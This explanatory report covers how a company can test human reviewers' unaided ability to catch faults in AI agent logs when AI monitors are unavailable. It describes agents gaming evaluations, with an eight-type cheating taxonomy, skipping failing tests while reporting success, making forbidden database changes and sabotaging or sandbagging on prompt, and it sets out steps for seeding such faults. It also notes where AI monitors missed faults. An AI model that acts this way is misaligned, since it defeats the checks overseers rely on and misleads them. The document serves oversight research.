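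The company can choose a rule that covers every file edit or only material ones, but reviewers must know which applies before the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a person who disagreed with an AI judge after treating certain file edits as immaterial, although the written definition covered any edit. On a test, this misunderstanding would look like a failure to notice the edit.

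Faults of omission are harder to use. Transluce found them difficult to judge because someone has to check the entire log to establish that the agent never did something. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, handles one kind of omission by listing in advance the files the agent should read, so that people can compare the log with the list. It also covers whether an agent used more resources than was reasonable, which careful people can easily disagree about. A first test should probably stick to faults that people can prove from the log alone.

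### What to remove and what to leave

Trattner calls the set of permitted resources the access regime. The test must exclude both the assistance in question and any other AI that does the same job, because reviewers without the summary could otherwise paste the log into a chatbot and ask for a new one.

"No AI" and "no tools" are different regimes:

| Resource | No AI | No tools |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary and risk score | removed | removed |
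| Chatbots and AI-based search | removed | removed |
| Ordinary text search | kept | removed |
| Technical documentation | kept | removed |
| The agent's instructions and the company's rules | kept | kept |
| The full raw log, including the agent's own messages | kept | kept |

The agent's closing report stays in both columns even though an AI wrote it, because it is part of what the reviewer has to judge.

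Whether reviewers can search the text matters a great deal for long logs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 logs of AI agents doing machine-learning research in which the agent had cheated to get a better score or the researchers had planted cheating to make it look that way. The median log had more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands was one. A million characters of ordinary prose takes roughly 12 hours to read, so a test on such logs without text search would mostly measure stamina. If reviewers can search, they can jump to the test runs, the edited files and the reported results, and much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for.

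The company needs to decide separately whether to allow simple automatic checks during a "no AI" test, since they are tools but not AI. Im wrote a program that compared whether each customer-service task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. Human annotators had confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent made a forbidden change, such as canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. The program caught all 11, while an AI judge approved all 11. The program had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a change. If the company leaves a program like this running during the test, the reviewers will seem to catch faults that the program caught for them. The results may fairly represent an outage in which the program keeps working, but they do not show whether the reviewers could find the same faults themselves.

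Taking away the AI does not make the reviewer independent of every source of error. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and an AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. They also note that a late verdict may be useless, so time is another resource to specify.

The 50% for the 20 reviewers refers to the "no AI" column, with no automatic checks. The reviewers have the full log, the agent's instructions, the company's rules, documentation and text search, and enough time to use them.

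### Natural errors

The company now needs logs for which it knows the right answers. Some will contain natural errors, meaning faults that an agent made in ordinary work and that someone later confirmed, for example after a software release failed. These are realistic but rare. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection. At that rate, someone would have to read about 2,200 sessions to find, say, 40 severe cases. Li and colleagues found that their agents seldom cheated when told not to, and that the cheating fell into only a few types.

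Known errors are also a biased sample, because they include only what somebody found. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, contains 10,919 agent runs. In 103 of them, a model tried to get around the limits of its task without being prompted to. METR found such runs by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack," and using AI to classify some of the transcripts. It then checked each one by hand. A run with an ordinary score and no telltale words could easily have been missed.

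This bias is a particular problem for testing overseers, because a company that takes its faulty logs from its AI monitor's alerts will test reviewers only on faults the monitor already catches. Unaided judgment matters most for the faults it misses. To find some of the missed faults, the company can trace software failures back to the agent that caused them, follow up users' complaints, and have people read a random sample of the logs that the monitor passed.

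### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault that someone plants in otherwise verified work. Gan and Gan recommend seeded errors where natural ones are too rare. They mention precedents in software testing and in the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators must practice. The company can use seeded errors in a separate test or, with more complications, in reviewers' live work.

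One way to make test cases is to tell an agent to misbehave. METR did this for most of its 1,505 prompted runs, in which models sabotaged tasks or deliberately underperformed. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they had been told to misbehave, so METR had another AI model remove those remarks. METR warns that many of the prompted examples are obvious and may be unrealistic.

The other way is to edit a finished log. Li and colleagues did this in three steps, which the company could follow to plant a disabled test:

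1. Choose a log that people have verified as sound. In this one, the agent repairs a function that handles dates, runs 142 tests, and all of them pass.
2. Insert the fault. The writer changes the test run at action 211 so that one test fails, and adds an action 212 in which the agent marks that test to be skipped.
3. Change everything later in the log that the fault would have affected. The next test run must show 141 tests passed and one skipped, and the list of changed files must include the test file. The agent's closing message still says that all tests passed.

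If the writer omits the third step, a reviewer may notice that the log contradicts itself, and the case will test whether reviewers can spot a doctored log. The writer also knows which action contains the fault, so the answer key can include its number. Reviewers who flag the log for an irrelevant reason then get no credit for finding the fault.

To avoid planting the same trick again and again, Li and colleagues worked from a list of eight types of cheating:

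| Type | Example from an AI research agent's log |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Write a result file that reports a perfect score |
| Altering the grader | Change the scoring program to keep the best run instead of the average |
| Using the answers | Train the model on the data reserved for testing it |
| Omission | Report the best version of the model instead of the required final one |
| Substitution | Evaluate with a smaller model than the task specifies |
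| Skipping the work | Present stored predictions from older methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Force predictions to match the known mix of answers in the test data |
| Exploiting the measurement | Return dummy text during a speed test |

People should check AI-generated cases. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers examined AI-generated logs and judged how realistic they were, whether they contained a fault, what type it was, and how hard it was to detect. They accepted about 81% of the logs and rejected more of those with subjective types of fault. Even when logs look realistic, people who catch the seeded faults in them may not catch natural ones.

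### Sound cases

Sound logs need to be checked as carefully as faulty ones, because the false-alarm rate depends on them. METR had people confirm that 1,014 of its runs were benign. It presumed that another 8,229 were benign and estimated that 6% of those labels were wrong. If the company used 160 unchecked logs of that quality as its sound cases, about 10 would contain faults. A perfect reviewer would flag all 10 and have a false-alarm rate of 6%, which is worse than the 20 reviewers' 5%.

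The sound logs should also resemble the faulty ones. If every faulty log is long and every sound one is short, reviewers can tell them apart by length without reading them. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of cheating and honest logs, matched METR's clean runs to its faulty ones by task and model where possible, and otherwise by task family.

Editing can also reveal which logs are faulty. METR avoided this by applying the same editing procedure to the reasoning from all its runs, including those with nothing to remove. A case writer can similarly make harmless edits to some of the sound logs.

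Some sound logs should closely resemble the faulty ones. In one, the agent skips a test because the user asked it to. In another, it skips a test and says so plainly in its report. Reviewers who flag every log containing the word "skip" will catch the planted fault but also wrongly flag these two logs.

### Settling the right answers

An *adjudicated case* is a test case for which people have settled the right answer independently of the person taking the test. Seeded errors take less work to adjudicate than natural cases because the answer is largely known in advance. Adjudicators only have to confirm that the planted action is a fault and that the log contains no other faults.

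In Im's study, two people separately labeled 120 customer-service episodes. They saw the company's policy, the conversation and the changes to the database, but not the AI judge's verdicts or the benchmark's answers.

| Question about the agent | Same answer | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did it handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75% | 0.48 |
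| Did it comply with the policy? | 74% | 0.31 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures for policy compliance come from a second attempt. On the first, the annotators agreed on only 65% of episodes, so they met, settled on a clearer criterion and judged the question again separately. Even then κ was low, partly because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. This matters for anyone writing cases about actions outside instructions, because two people can read the same policy and still disagree on about a quarter of episodes.

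The two annotators disagreed about at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes. They resolved these disagreements in a meeting where they reviewed the evidence, wrote down a reason for each final answer and kept their original answers on record. However, one annotator was Im and the other was a colleague at the same organization, so they may have shared assumptions that outsiders would question.

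How to resolve a disagreement between adjudicators depends on its cause. If one of them misread the definition, as happened in the continuation audits, they can correct the answer. If the definition does not cover the case, they should amend it and judge every affected case again. If the log lacks the necessary evidence, the company should add it or drop the case. Offering a "can't tell" option, as the continuation audits did, makes such cases easy to identify. If informed people still disagree after these steps, the case should not count toward anyone's score.

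*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* settles disagreements by a majority vote of three annotators. This always produces an answer, but when the vote is two to one, a reviewer who agrees with the outvoted annotator is scored as wrong. Trattner recommends documenting disagreements however they are settled.

Dropping disputed cases doesn't have to make the test too easy, because a fault can be hard to find even when no one would dispute it. A forbidden command is easy to overlook among 264 commands, but few people would fail to recognize it once someone had pointed to it. The test needs many cases of this kind, and seeding is a good way to make them.

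### Keeping the assistant out of the answer key

Adjudicators should not see verdicts from the assistance that the test removes. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) compared automatic labels on agent logs with human review. Their log viewer displays the automatic labels and lets reviewers override them. This makes errors easy to correct, but it may also encourage reviewers to agree with the labels. When a reviewer leaves a label unchanged, we cannot tell whether they judged it correct or deferred to it.

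Deference to an AI monitor does more damage when it affects the answer key. Suppose the monitor approves a forbidden cancellation and the adjudicators who write the key go along with it. A reviewer who correctly flags the log is then marked as raising a false alarm, while one who misses the fault gets credit. The test now measures agreement with the monitor instead of the unaided judgment it was meant to measure.

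Asking an AI judge the same question again does not reliably reveal its mistakes. Im's AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of episodes, yet it approved all 11 forbidden changes, or 10 when it could read the full transcripts. A judge built on a stronger model approved 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct episodes.

Li and colleagues had two different AI models audit their seeded logs and called in people only where the models disagreed, so any mistake that both models made would have gone through. This risk is smaller for seeded errors, because the auditors only have to confirm a fault whose location is known. Finding a fault is much harder. When the same two models had to locate the cheating commands themselves, they scored only 51 and 52 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed commands and wrongly flagged ones.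 For natural cases, people should record their own verdicts before asking an AI model what they overlooked, then check its suggestions against the log.

The adjudicators may also have lost some of their unaided judgment. The company can reduce its dependence on their ability to spot faults by giving them more than the reviewers get: extra time, the software itself, the ability to rerun the disabled test, and knowledge of what later went wrong.

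### Near and far transfer

Reviewers who have practiced on disabled tests may learn to spot disabled tests and little else. A transfer test checks whether they can apply what they learned to different cases, and its designer must decide how different those cases should be.

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether people can transfer skills to very different situations. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on researchers who did not specify how the situations differed and so compared "apples and oranges." They set out nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for the context.

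| Dimension | What it could mean for log review |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed routine, such as opening the test results, or a general principle, such as comparing claims with the record |
| Performance change | Whether the test looks for speed, accuracy or a better approach |
| Memory demands | Whether the case suggests which check to make or reviewers must think of it themselves |
| Knowledge domain | Software repair or customer service |
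| Physical context | A training room or the reviewer's own desk |
| Temporal context | The next day or several months later |
| Functional context | An exercise or a decision with real consequences |
| Social context | Working alone or with colleagues |
| Modality | A written log or a video replay of the agent's screen |

A case can be near on one dimension and far on another, so Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to look for a single figure for how well far transfer works. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but many critical conditions were still untested.

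Trattner offers a simpler scheme for fact-checking, with three grades. Near cases resemble the practiced ones in subject and in the structure of the evidence. Intermediate cases keep the subject but require a different kind of evidence. Far cases require the same strategy in a different subject. The scheme adapts easily to agent logs. Say that reviewers have practiced on logs in which a coding agent skips a failing test and reports that all tests passed:

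| Grade | Example of a new faulty log |
|---|---|
| Near | In a different program, a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it accepts the wrong result, and reports that all tests passed. |
| Intermediate | A coding agent reports that its change made a program 40% faster. The log shows that it started the speed measurement in the background and never read the result. |
| Far | A customer-service agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund. The log shows that the payment system rejected the request. |

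Reviewers can find all three faults the same way, by finding the agent's claim and then looking for the action and result that would support it. Each grade needs several different cases, some faulty and some sound. If all the unfamiliar logs were faulty, reviewers could flag them correctly just because they were unfamiliar.

Scores at different distances should be kept separate because they can respond to different influences. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation. Eight weeks later, the trainees played a mission they had practiced and then one they had never seen. Those who had trained over two weeks instead of one did better only on the familiar mission, while those who had watched refresher videos during the eight weeks did better only on the new one. A combined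 score would have partly hidden both results. However, the new mission was also the hardest in the study, so its difficulty may explain part of the contrast. Commanding a simulated fleet is also only loosely comparable to reading logs.

Which grades to include depends on what the company is preparing for. If the AI service goes down for a day, reviewers will face their usual logs, and near cases are enough. But Gan and Gan note that a checker may also fail because the work has drifted beyond what it can handle, and then people get unfamiliar cases too. The 20 reviewers scored 50% on near cases. They might score much lower on far cases, and that alone would not mean they had lost any skill.

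### Checking that cases are new

Trattner recommends using separate sets of cases for practice and for each test, so that reviewers don't answer from memory. The sets should be checked for overlap in wording and meaning, and a person should review the results. For agent logs, the company should exclude anything the reviewer has handled at work and any other logs from the same incident. Software can find repeated text, but a person is needed to notice that two logs contain the same trick with different file names.

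Cases can also contain clues to their answers. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to write test problems for other agents. An AI reviewer found that supposedly neutral files contained notes disclosing the answers, which helped explain why the agents taking the test scored near the maximum. Other problems used programming mistakes so well known that the agents had probably memorized them. Stray notes and textbook examples can help human reviewers too. Some reviewers may also have already read published cases, which is partly why METR kept about a third of its runs private.

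### Matched sets and rotation

Testing people twice requires two sets of cases, and one will probably be harder. Trattner warns that a difference between scores on two sets of unknown difficulty measures neither learning nor loss of skill. For example, the scores of Arthur's trainees rose over the course of training but sometimes fell when a session introduced a new mission, even though the trainees had not become worse at the game since the previous session.

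The company can begin by matching sets A and B as closely as possible, with the same mix of fault classes and transfer grades, logs of similar length, and faults at similar depths. Seeding makes this easier because a writer can plant the same kind of fault in two logs. Arthur and colleagues made versions of each mission that differed only in where the ships and bases were. Such close copies are well matched, but a log reviewer might recognize the second as a variation on the first. The company should also try the sets on other people and remove cases that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong, since those cannot show much change.

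Matching is never perfect, so Trattner also recommends rotating the sets. Suppose set B is harder than it looks. The 20 reviewers catch 55% of the faulty logs in set A and 45% in set B, and their ability does not change between March and September.

| Who takes which set | March | September | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 take A, then B | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
| 10 take A, then B; the other 10 take B, then A | 50% | 50% | none |

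In the first row, the harder set makes the reviewers seem to have declined. In the second, the company has divided the reviewers at random, so the difference between the sets cancels out. If the reviewers had lost 8 points, the second row would show a fall from 50% to 42%. Rotation works only if reviewers do not discuss the cases between the tests, because both sets are used again in September. It also corrects the team's average but not individual scores, so a reviewer who went from A to B may still seem to have declined.

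### Replacing cases as models change

Cases go out of date. A set made from one model's logs partly tests familiarity with that model's habits, such as how it phrases its reports and where it tends to cut corners. METR's runs come from 21 models, which reduces this problem, but new models keep arriving. Their logs may be longer or contain less readable reasoning, as experts interviewed by the UK's AI Security Institute expect. If the reasoning disappears from the logs, reviewers may score lower because they have less evidence, even if their ability is unchanged.

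If the company replaces every case at once, it cannot tell whether a lower score comes from the reviewers or the new cases. It could replace perhaps a quarter of each set at a time. If scores then drop only on the new cases, those cases are probably harder, but if scores also drop on the older ones, a change in the reviewers becomes more likely. Reviewers must not have seen the older cases before, so the company needs more cases than any one reviewer will ever see. It will eventually have to retire every case, because a steady score on logs from models that nobody uses anymore is weak evidence that reviewers can judge current models.

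## Deciding when to test, and using the test as practice

The company now has two matched sets of logs and plans to use them in March and September, but nothing so far justifies a six-month gap. If unaided judgment fades within weeks, the company will rely for most of each half-year on a skill its reviewers no longer have. The company could test much less often if that judgment lasts for years. The test also affects its own results, because reviewers who work through dozens of logs without help are practicing the skill it measures.

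The *retention interval* is the time between the last relevant practice and the test. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how skill loss grows with this interval, mostly using tasks quite unlike reading agent logs.

### How fast skills fade without use

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In 1998 Winfred Arthur, who later led the naval warfare experiment, and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) summarizes their findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People lost almost nothing within a day, and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without use. An average performer who drops by one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the scores at the end of training. The loss was larger on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones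 (0.75), and larger for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33). Log review is a cognitive task, and hit and false-alarm rates measure accuracy.

The figure for a year or more is uncertain because only 2% of the results came from intervals that long, while about half came from a week or less. The loss did not grow steadily with time. It averaged about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.4 after three to six months. The smaller loss at one to three months probably reflects the different tasks used at different intervals, rather than people regaining skill. Some of the tasks were also artificial, such as memorizing nonsense syllables.

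*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. After about 6.5 months, people had lost half the accuracy they had gained in training. Losing half the gain took 13 months for speed and 11 months for measures that combined the two.

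Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, shows where the 6.5 months comes from. Training raised accuracy by about 1.5 standard deviations. The best-fitting line through the later results starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations right after training and drops another 0.08 a month, so half the gain is gone in a little over six months.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) combined 111 results from workplace-relevant training. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. It was 0.08 within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 at longer intervals, with no clear linear relationship to time.

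Wang's result is weaker evidence against steady loss than it sounds. According to Tatel, none of Wang's data came from intervals longer than 180 days, so the analysis could not show what happens over a year. Wang's regression, which included several factors, also linked longer intervals to greater loss. The studies therefore agree that people lose more skill the longer they go without using it, but they do not establish a curve that a company could apply to its own staff.

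Tasks also differ too much for one curve to fit them all. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the interval accounted for only about 14% of the variation among accuracy results. Gawron's review of older studies, *The Doing* (2019), describes two with contrasting results. Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days. Sitterley and Berge had people fly a simulated spacecraft. The participants were much worse at procedures after one month, but their continuous control of the craft held up fairly well for three months.

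### What carries over to overseers

Nobody has measured a half-life for log review, and the 2025 figures don't provide one because they are for procedural skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. Tatel excluded visual search and any test in which people only had to recognize the right answer, so a study of log reviewers would not have qualified.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers will lose their skill faster than this. Arthur found that skill faded more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and Wang found the greatest loss on tasks with moderate mental demands and minimal physical ones, which fairly describes reading a log. The spacecraft results also fit, as does Casner's study, in which pilots could still fly by hand but struggled to navigate. Other evidence suggests slower loss. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world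 tasks than on laboratory tasks, and that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones.

The other major difference is that overseers with AI help practice less but don't stop. A reviewer with an AI summary still opens some logs, and may read a suspicious one closely. Meta-analyses of complete disuse could therefore overstate how much skill these overseers lose.

Tatel also looked at studies in which people had occasional chances to use the skill between training and the test. Accuracy fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations a month in these studies, compared with 0.08 where people had no such chances, but the initial loss was 0.59 standard deviations larger. The regression therefore predicts that people with occasional practice will do worse than people with none until about ten months have passed. Practice is unlikely to have caused this difference. The regression compares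 separate studies, which differed in their tasks and participants, so it cannot isolate the effect of occasional practice.

A closer parallel is a 1967 study by Caines and Danoff, which Gawron summarizes. It compared military pilots whose job was flying with pilots who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies, from takeoff to navigation and landing, and those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more had significantly more than those who had done so for less time. The air force did not assign pilots to these groups at random, so the less capable ones may have ended up flying less. Still, the results suggest that people who practice only a little can fall short of the standard that regular work maintains, and that the shortfall can grow over years.

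### Quarterly, half-yearly and yearly tests

Even a borrowed half-life is useful for comparing schedules. Suppose the skill reviewers gained in training fades exponentially, so that they lose the same fraction of what remains each month. With a half-life of 6.5 months, the share of the gain left after *t* months is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6.5. Tatel fitted a straight line instead, so the table also includes straight-line figures for comparison. The last column shows exponential loss at half the rate, in case reviewers' remaining practice slows it down.

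| Months without practice | Half-life 6.5 months | Straight line | Half-life 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% | 85% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% | 73% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 53% |

The two versions of the 6.5-month estimate nearly agree at six months and diverge by a year. There are also few data at that length, since only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis were longer than 12 months. Doubling the half-life matters more than changing the shape of the curve. People with a half-life of 13 months decline as much between yearly tests as people with a half-life of 6.5 months do between half-yearly tests.

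To see what this means for the 20 reviewers, imagine that they caught 20% of faulty logs before training and 50% after it. Their gain was 30 percentage points. Suppose too that they get no unaided practice between tests, and that retraining after each test brings them back to 50%. Treating the gain as if it shrank evenly in percentage points, which is only roughly right, gives these hit rates for a half-life of 6.5 months:

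| Schedule | Just before the next test | Average between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 42% | 46% |
| Half-yearly | 36% | 42% |
| Yearly | 28% | 37% |

With yearly tests, the company would find in December that its reviewers had lost most of what they learned in January and had been well below 50% since the summer. Half-yearly tests would raise the average by about 5 points. Quarterly tests would add another 4 but double the number of tests again. They would also have to detect a smaller change, because the expected drop over three months is 8 points, which can be hard to distinguish from chance in a team of 20.

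Testing every six months is a reasonable starting point for a company with no data of its own. That interval is based on a half-life taken from other skills, and the company should replace that figure once it can estimate how quickly its own team loses unaided judgment.

Reviewers who take the test on the same day can also have very different retention intervals. One may have judged 30 raw logs during an outage last week, while another has not worked without the summary since spring. The company should record when each reviewer last judged a log unaided and how many they have judged since the previous test. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of six months without outages for a decline in the quality of the staff.

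### How reactor operators and airline pilots stay current

Two older professions combine periodic tests with a minimum amount of recent practice. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), requires operators at nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before they can resume.

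Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination as part of a requalification program that lasts no more than 24 months. The program covers emergencies an operator may never meet in ordinary work. Operators practice some of them every year, including losses of coolant and electrical power, and others every two years, such as control rods that will not move. They can use a simulator for events they can't rehearse at the plant. The test results show where each operator needs retraining, and the regulator can require more training before someone who fails returns to duty.

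The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising these regulations. In a February 2026 slide presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, the agency said it expected to publish a proposal in April. The requirements described here were still in the regulations in early August.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* sets a simpler rule for airline pilots. A pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in a real aircraft or in an approved simulator. A pilot who has not must make three under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing at the lowest visibility the airline is allowed. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying the pilot as proficient. This requirement adds to the regular training and checks under the airline rules.

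In both professions, someone who has been away too long has to work under supervision before returning. Both also use tests or simulators for situations that are too rare for ordinary practice to cover. An oversight team could copy these features, but copying the specific numbers would be harder to justify, since neither regulation bases them on measurements of skill loss.

The value of a rule about recent practice also depends on which activity it counts. The pilot rule counts takeoffs and landings, so a pilot can meet it by making three of each without navigating by beacon and paper chart, a task that gave trouble to nearly all the working pilots Casner tested.

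An oversight team could easily make the same mistake. If a rule required reviewers to handle 200 logs a quarter, they could meet it by reading 200 AI summaries. The rule should instead count logs on which the reviewer recorded a verdict before opening the summary or the score. The company might start with ten of these a month, include some faulty logs among them, and require a supervised session for anyone who misses the quota. The number ten is a guess, but the quota would at least give reviewers practice in judging logs without AI help.

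### Making practice last

If reviewers are going to spend time reading logs unaided, what they learn from the practice should last. The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term *desirable difficulty* in the 1990s for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later performance. He and Elizabeth Bjork have applied it to several ways of arranging practice. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so a beginner would learn very little from a million-character log with no instructions.

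Recalling something strengthens the memory of it more than studying it again does. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students learned a short prose passage over four periods. Some read it in all four, while others spent one or three of the periods writing down what they remembered, without feedback. Each student took a final test either five minutes or a week later.

| Use of the four periods | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
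|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 78% | 56% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 71% | 61% |

Students who kept rereading a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but far less after a week. This long-term benefit of recall is called the testing effect. It suggests that reviewers would learn more from judging a raw log themselves than from reading an explained example of a fault. But the benefit may be smaller for reviewers, because the students recalled the same passage each time, whereas reviewers have to recognize faults in logs they have never seen.

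**Spacing.** People usually remember more if they spread practice out. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people landscapes by 12 artists and then asked who had painted various new ones. For half of the artists, they showed the paintings one after another, and for the other half, they mixed them with other artists' paintings. People identified the artist of about 60% of the new paintings when they had seen that artist's work spread out, and about 35% when they had seen it all together. Yet most believed that seeing an artist's work all together had helped them at least as much.

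This task is closer to log review because the final test used new cases. But mixing the paintings also made it easier to compare artists, so the time between paintings by the same artist may not fully explain the result. Either way, a reviewer would probably learn more from a mixture of disabled tests, false reports and forbidden actions than from spending a morning on each type.

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments and found that the longer people had to remember something, the longer the best gap between study sessions. In a 2008 experiment, the same group taught facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review after gaps of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test a year away, the best gap was about 5 to 10% of that year, or roughly three to five weeks. Reviewing ten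 logs unaided each month would fit these results better than reviewing 60 on one day every six months.

These findings concern verbal recall, and the evidence on other skills is weaker. Cepeda and colleagues describe an earlier review by Moss in which spacing helped in over 80% of studies of verbal learning but only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as arithmetic. Half of the intellectual-skill studies showed no effect. In another review, Donovan and Radosevich found that longer gaps produced smaller benefits for skills such as typing and music, although Cepeda and colleagues note that this review omitted at least 55 relevant articles. Monthly practice is therefore a sensible default for log reviewers, but nobody has shown that it is the best schedule.

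**Variation.** Practice under varied conditions can prepare people for conditions they have not met. In a 1978 experiment by Kerr and Booth, children threw beanbags at a target they could not see while throwing. Those who had practiced from two and four feet later did better from three feet than children who had practiced only from three. Reviewers could likewise practice on logs from several agents and with different forms of the same kind of fault, so the earlier distinction between near and far cases applies to practice as well as testing.

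**Delayed feedback.** Immediate correction helps people during practice, but they can come to depend on it. In a 1989 experiment, Schmidt and colleagues had people learn a precisely timed arm movement. Those who saw their errors only after every 15 attempts did worse during practice than those who saw them after each attempt, but better on a test without feedback two days later. Judging a log is a very different task, but a reviewer who gets the answer after every log has less reason to develop their own sense of whether a verdict is right, which is all they will have during an outage.

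A team that switches to mixed, spaced cases with delayed answers may score lower in the first few sessions, so the company should judge the change by a later test and not by the practice scores.

### How the test changes the result

The same findings complicate measurement. If judging logs without help is good practice, a test of unaided judgment is also practice, and taking the March test may raise the September score. Feedback adds to the effect, but the students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment benefited from recalling the passage even though nobody told them what they had got wrong.

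Some evidence of this comes from practical skills. Gawron describes a 1969 study by Grimsley in which army trainees learned to operate a missile launch panel. When tested at six weeks, trainees who had also returned at four weeks got more right than those who had not. Grimsley was comparing methods of retraining, so the four-week session retrained the trainees as well as testing them. A company that goes through the answers with its reviewers after each test does much the same.

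If the company wants to know whether its reviewers could handle an outage tomorrow, their current score is the right one to use, because the practice they got from earlier tests is part of their preparation. If it wants to know whether working with AI summaries weakens judgment, the score is misleading, because practice from the tests has offset some of the loss. The score would also be a poor guide to the judgment of another team that uses the same summaries but takes no tests.

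To separate loss from the effect of testing, the company needs people who have not taken the earlier test. Tatel describes a design with three groups: one returns only after the first interval, one only after the second, and one after both. Few studies of skill retention use it. With random assignment, the company can manage with the last two groups, because those who take both tests also supply the first result. It could test ten of the 20 reviewers in March and all of them in September. The results might look like this:

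| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reviewers tested both times | 50% | 47% |
| 10 reviewers tested only in September | not tested | 40% |

The company chose the groups at random, so the second ten would probably also have scored about 50% in March. Without the first test, they therefore lost about 10 points in six months. The first row shows a loss of only 3 points, so taking the test reduced the loss by about 7 points, and the company would underestimate the loss without testing if it looked at that row alone. In groups of ten, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the company would have to repeat the comparison over several rounds or combine its results with those of other teams. Each group should also split the two sets of logs evenly, as in the rotation described earlier.

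The untested reviewers should do the same daily work and the same quota of unaided logs as everyone else. They miss the practice the test provides, so different people should go untested each round. This makes the comparison somewhat less clear, because by the second year everyone will have taken at least one test.

Staggering the tests is another way to get people who haven't been tested before. The company could test five randomly chosen reviewers each quarter, so that each person takes one test a year and the company gets four readings. In the first year, everyone would be taking the test for the first time, so the readings would show how the team's judgment changed over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months without earlier tests affecting it, but each reading would depend on only five people.

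### When to give feedback

Reviewers should learn the answers only after everyone has finished the round. If the company gives feedback after each log, a reviewer who misses a disabled test in the third log will look for one in the fourth, and the score will partly reflect what the reviewer learned during the round. Early feedback also lets reviewers who finish on Monday tell those who start on Thursday what to look for. Any untested comparison group has to wait for the answers until it has taken its own test.

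Once the round closes, the company should go through the answers with the reviewers, with the logs open and the faulty actions marked. Withholding feedback until the end of a study lasting a year or more would give a cleaner measure of loss, but until then a reviewer who wrongly believes that agents may switch off failing tests would go on approving such logs at work. For a team with real oversight duties, it is better to correct the mistake and use the comparison group to measure how much the correction changed later scores.

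The company will also have to stop testing people on cases it has discussed, at least the people who took part in the discussion. This conflicts with the rotation of sets A and B, which reuses the March logs in September. To explain the March answers in April, the company must either prepare a third and a fourth set for September or rotate the sets within a single round and use different logs in the next.

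Even without feedback, people improve during a test because they are relearning. In the earliest studies of retention, people who returned to typewriting or juggling after years away started below their old level but regained it much faster than they had first reached it. Sitterley and Berge's spacecraft operators improved after one warm-up run and were proficient again after five. Tatel therefore recommends treating only the first attempt after a break as a measure of retention, and suspects that many published estimates of skill loss are too low because researchers included later attempts in their averages.

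One log is too little to score a reviewer on, but the company can give each person the logs in a different random order and compare the team's results on the first ten with those on the last ten. Suppose the team catches 35% of the faults in the first ten logs and 50% in the last ten. Its overall score would fall between the two and wouldn't show how well reviewers work at the start of an outage or a few hours later. A rise like this would also suggest an easy precaution: reviewers could work through a few practice logs at the start of an outage before judging real ones, though this wouldn't help on an ordinary day when the summary is wrong and nobody knows it.

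## Announced examinations, hidden errors and withheld assistance

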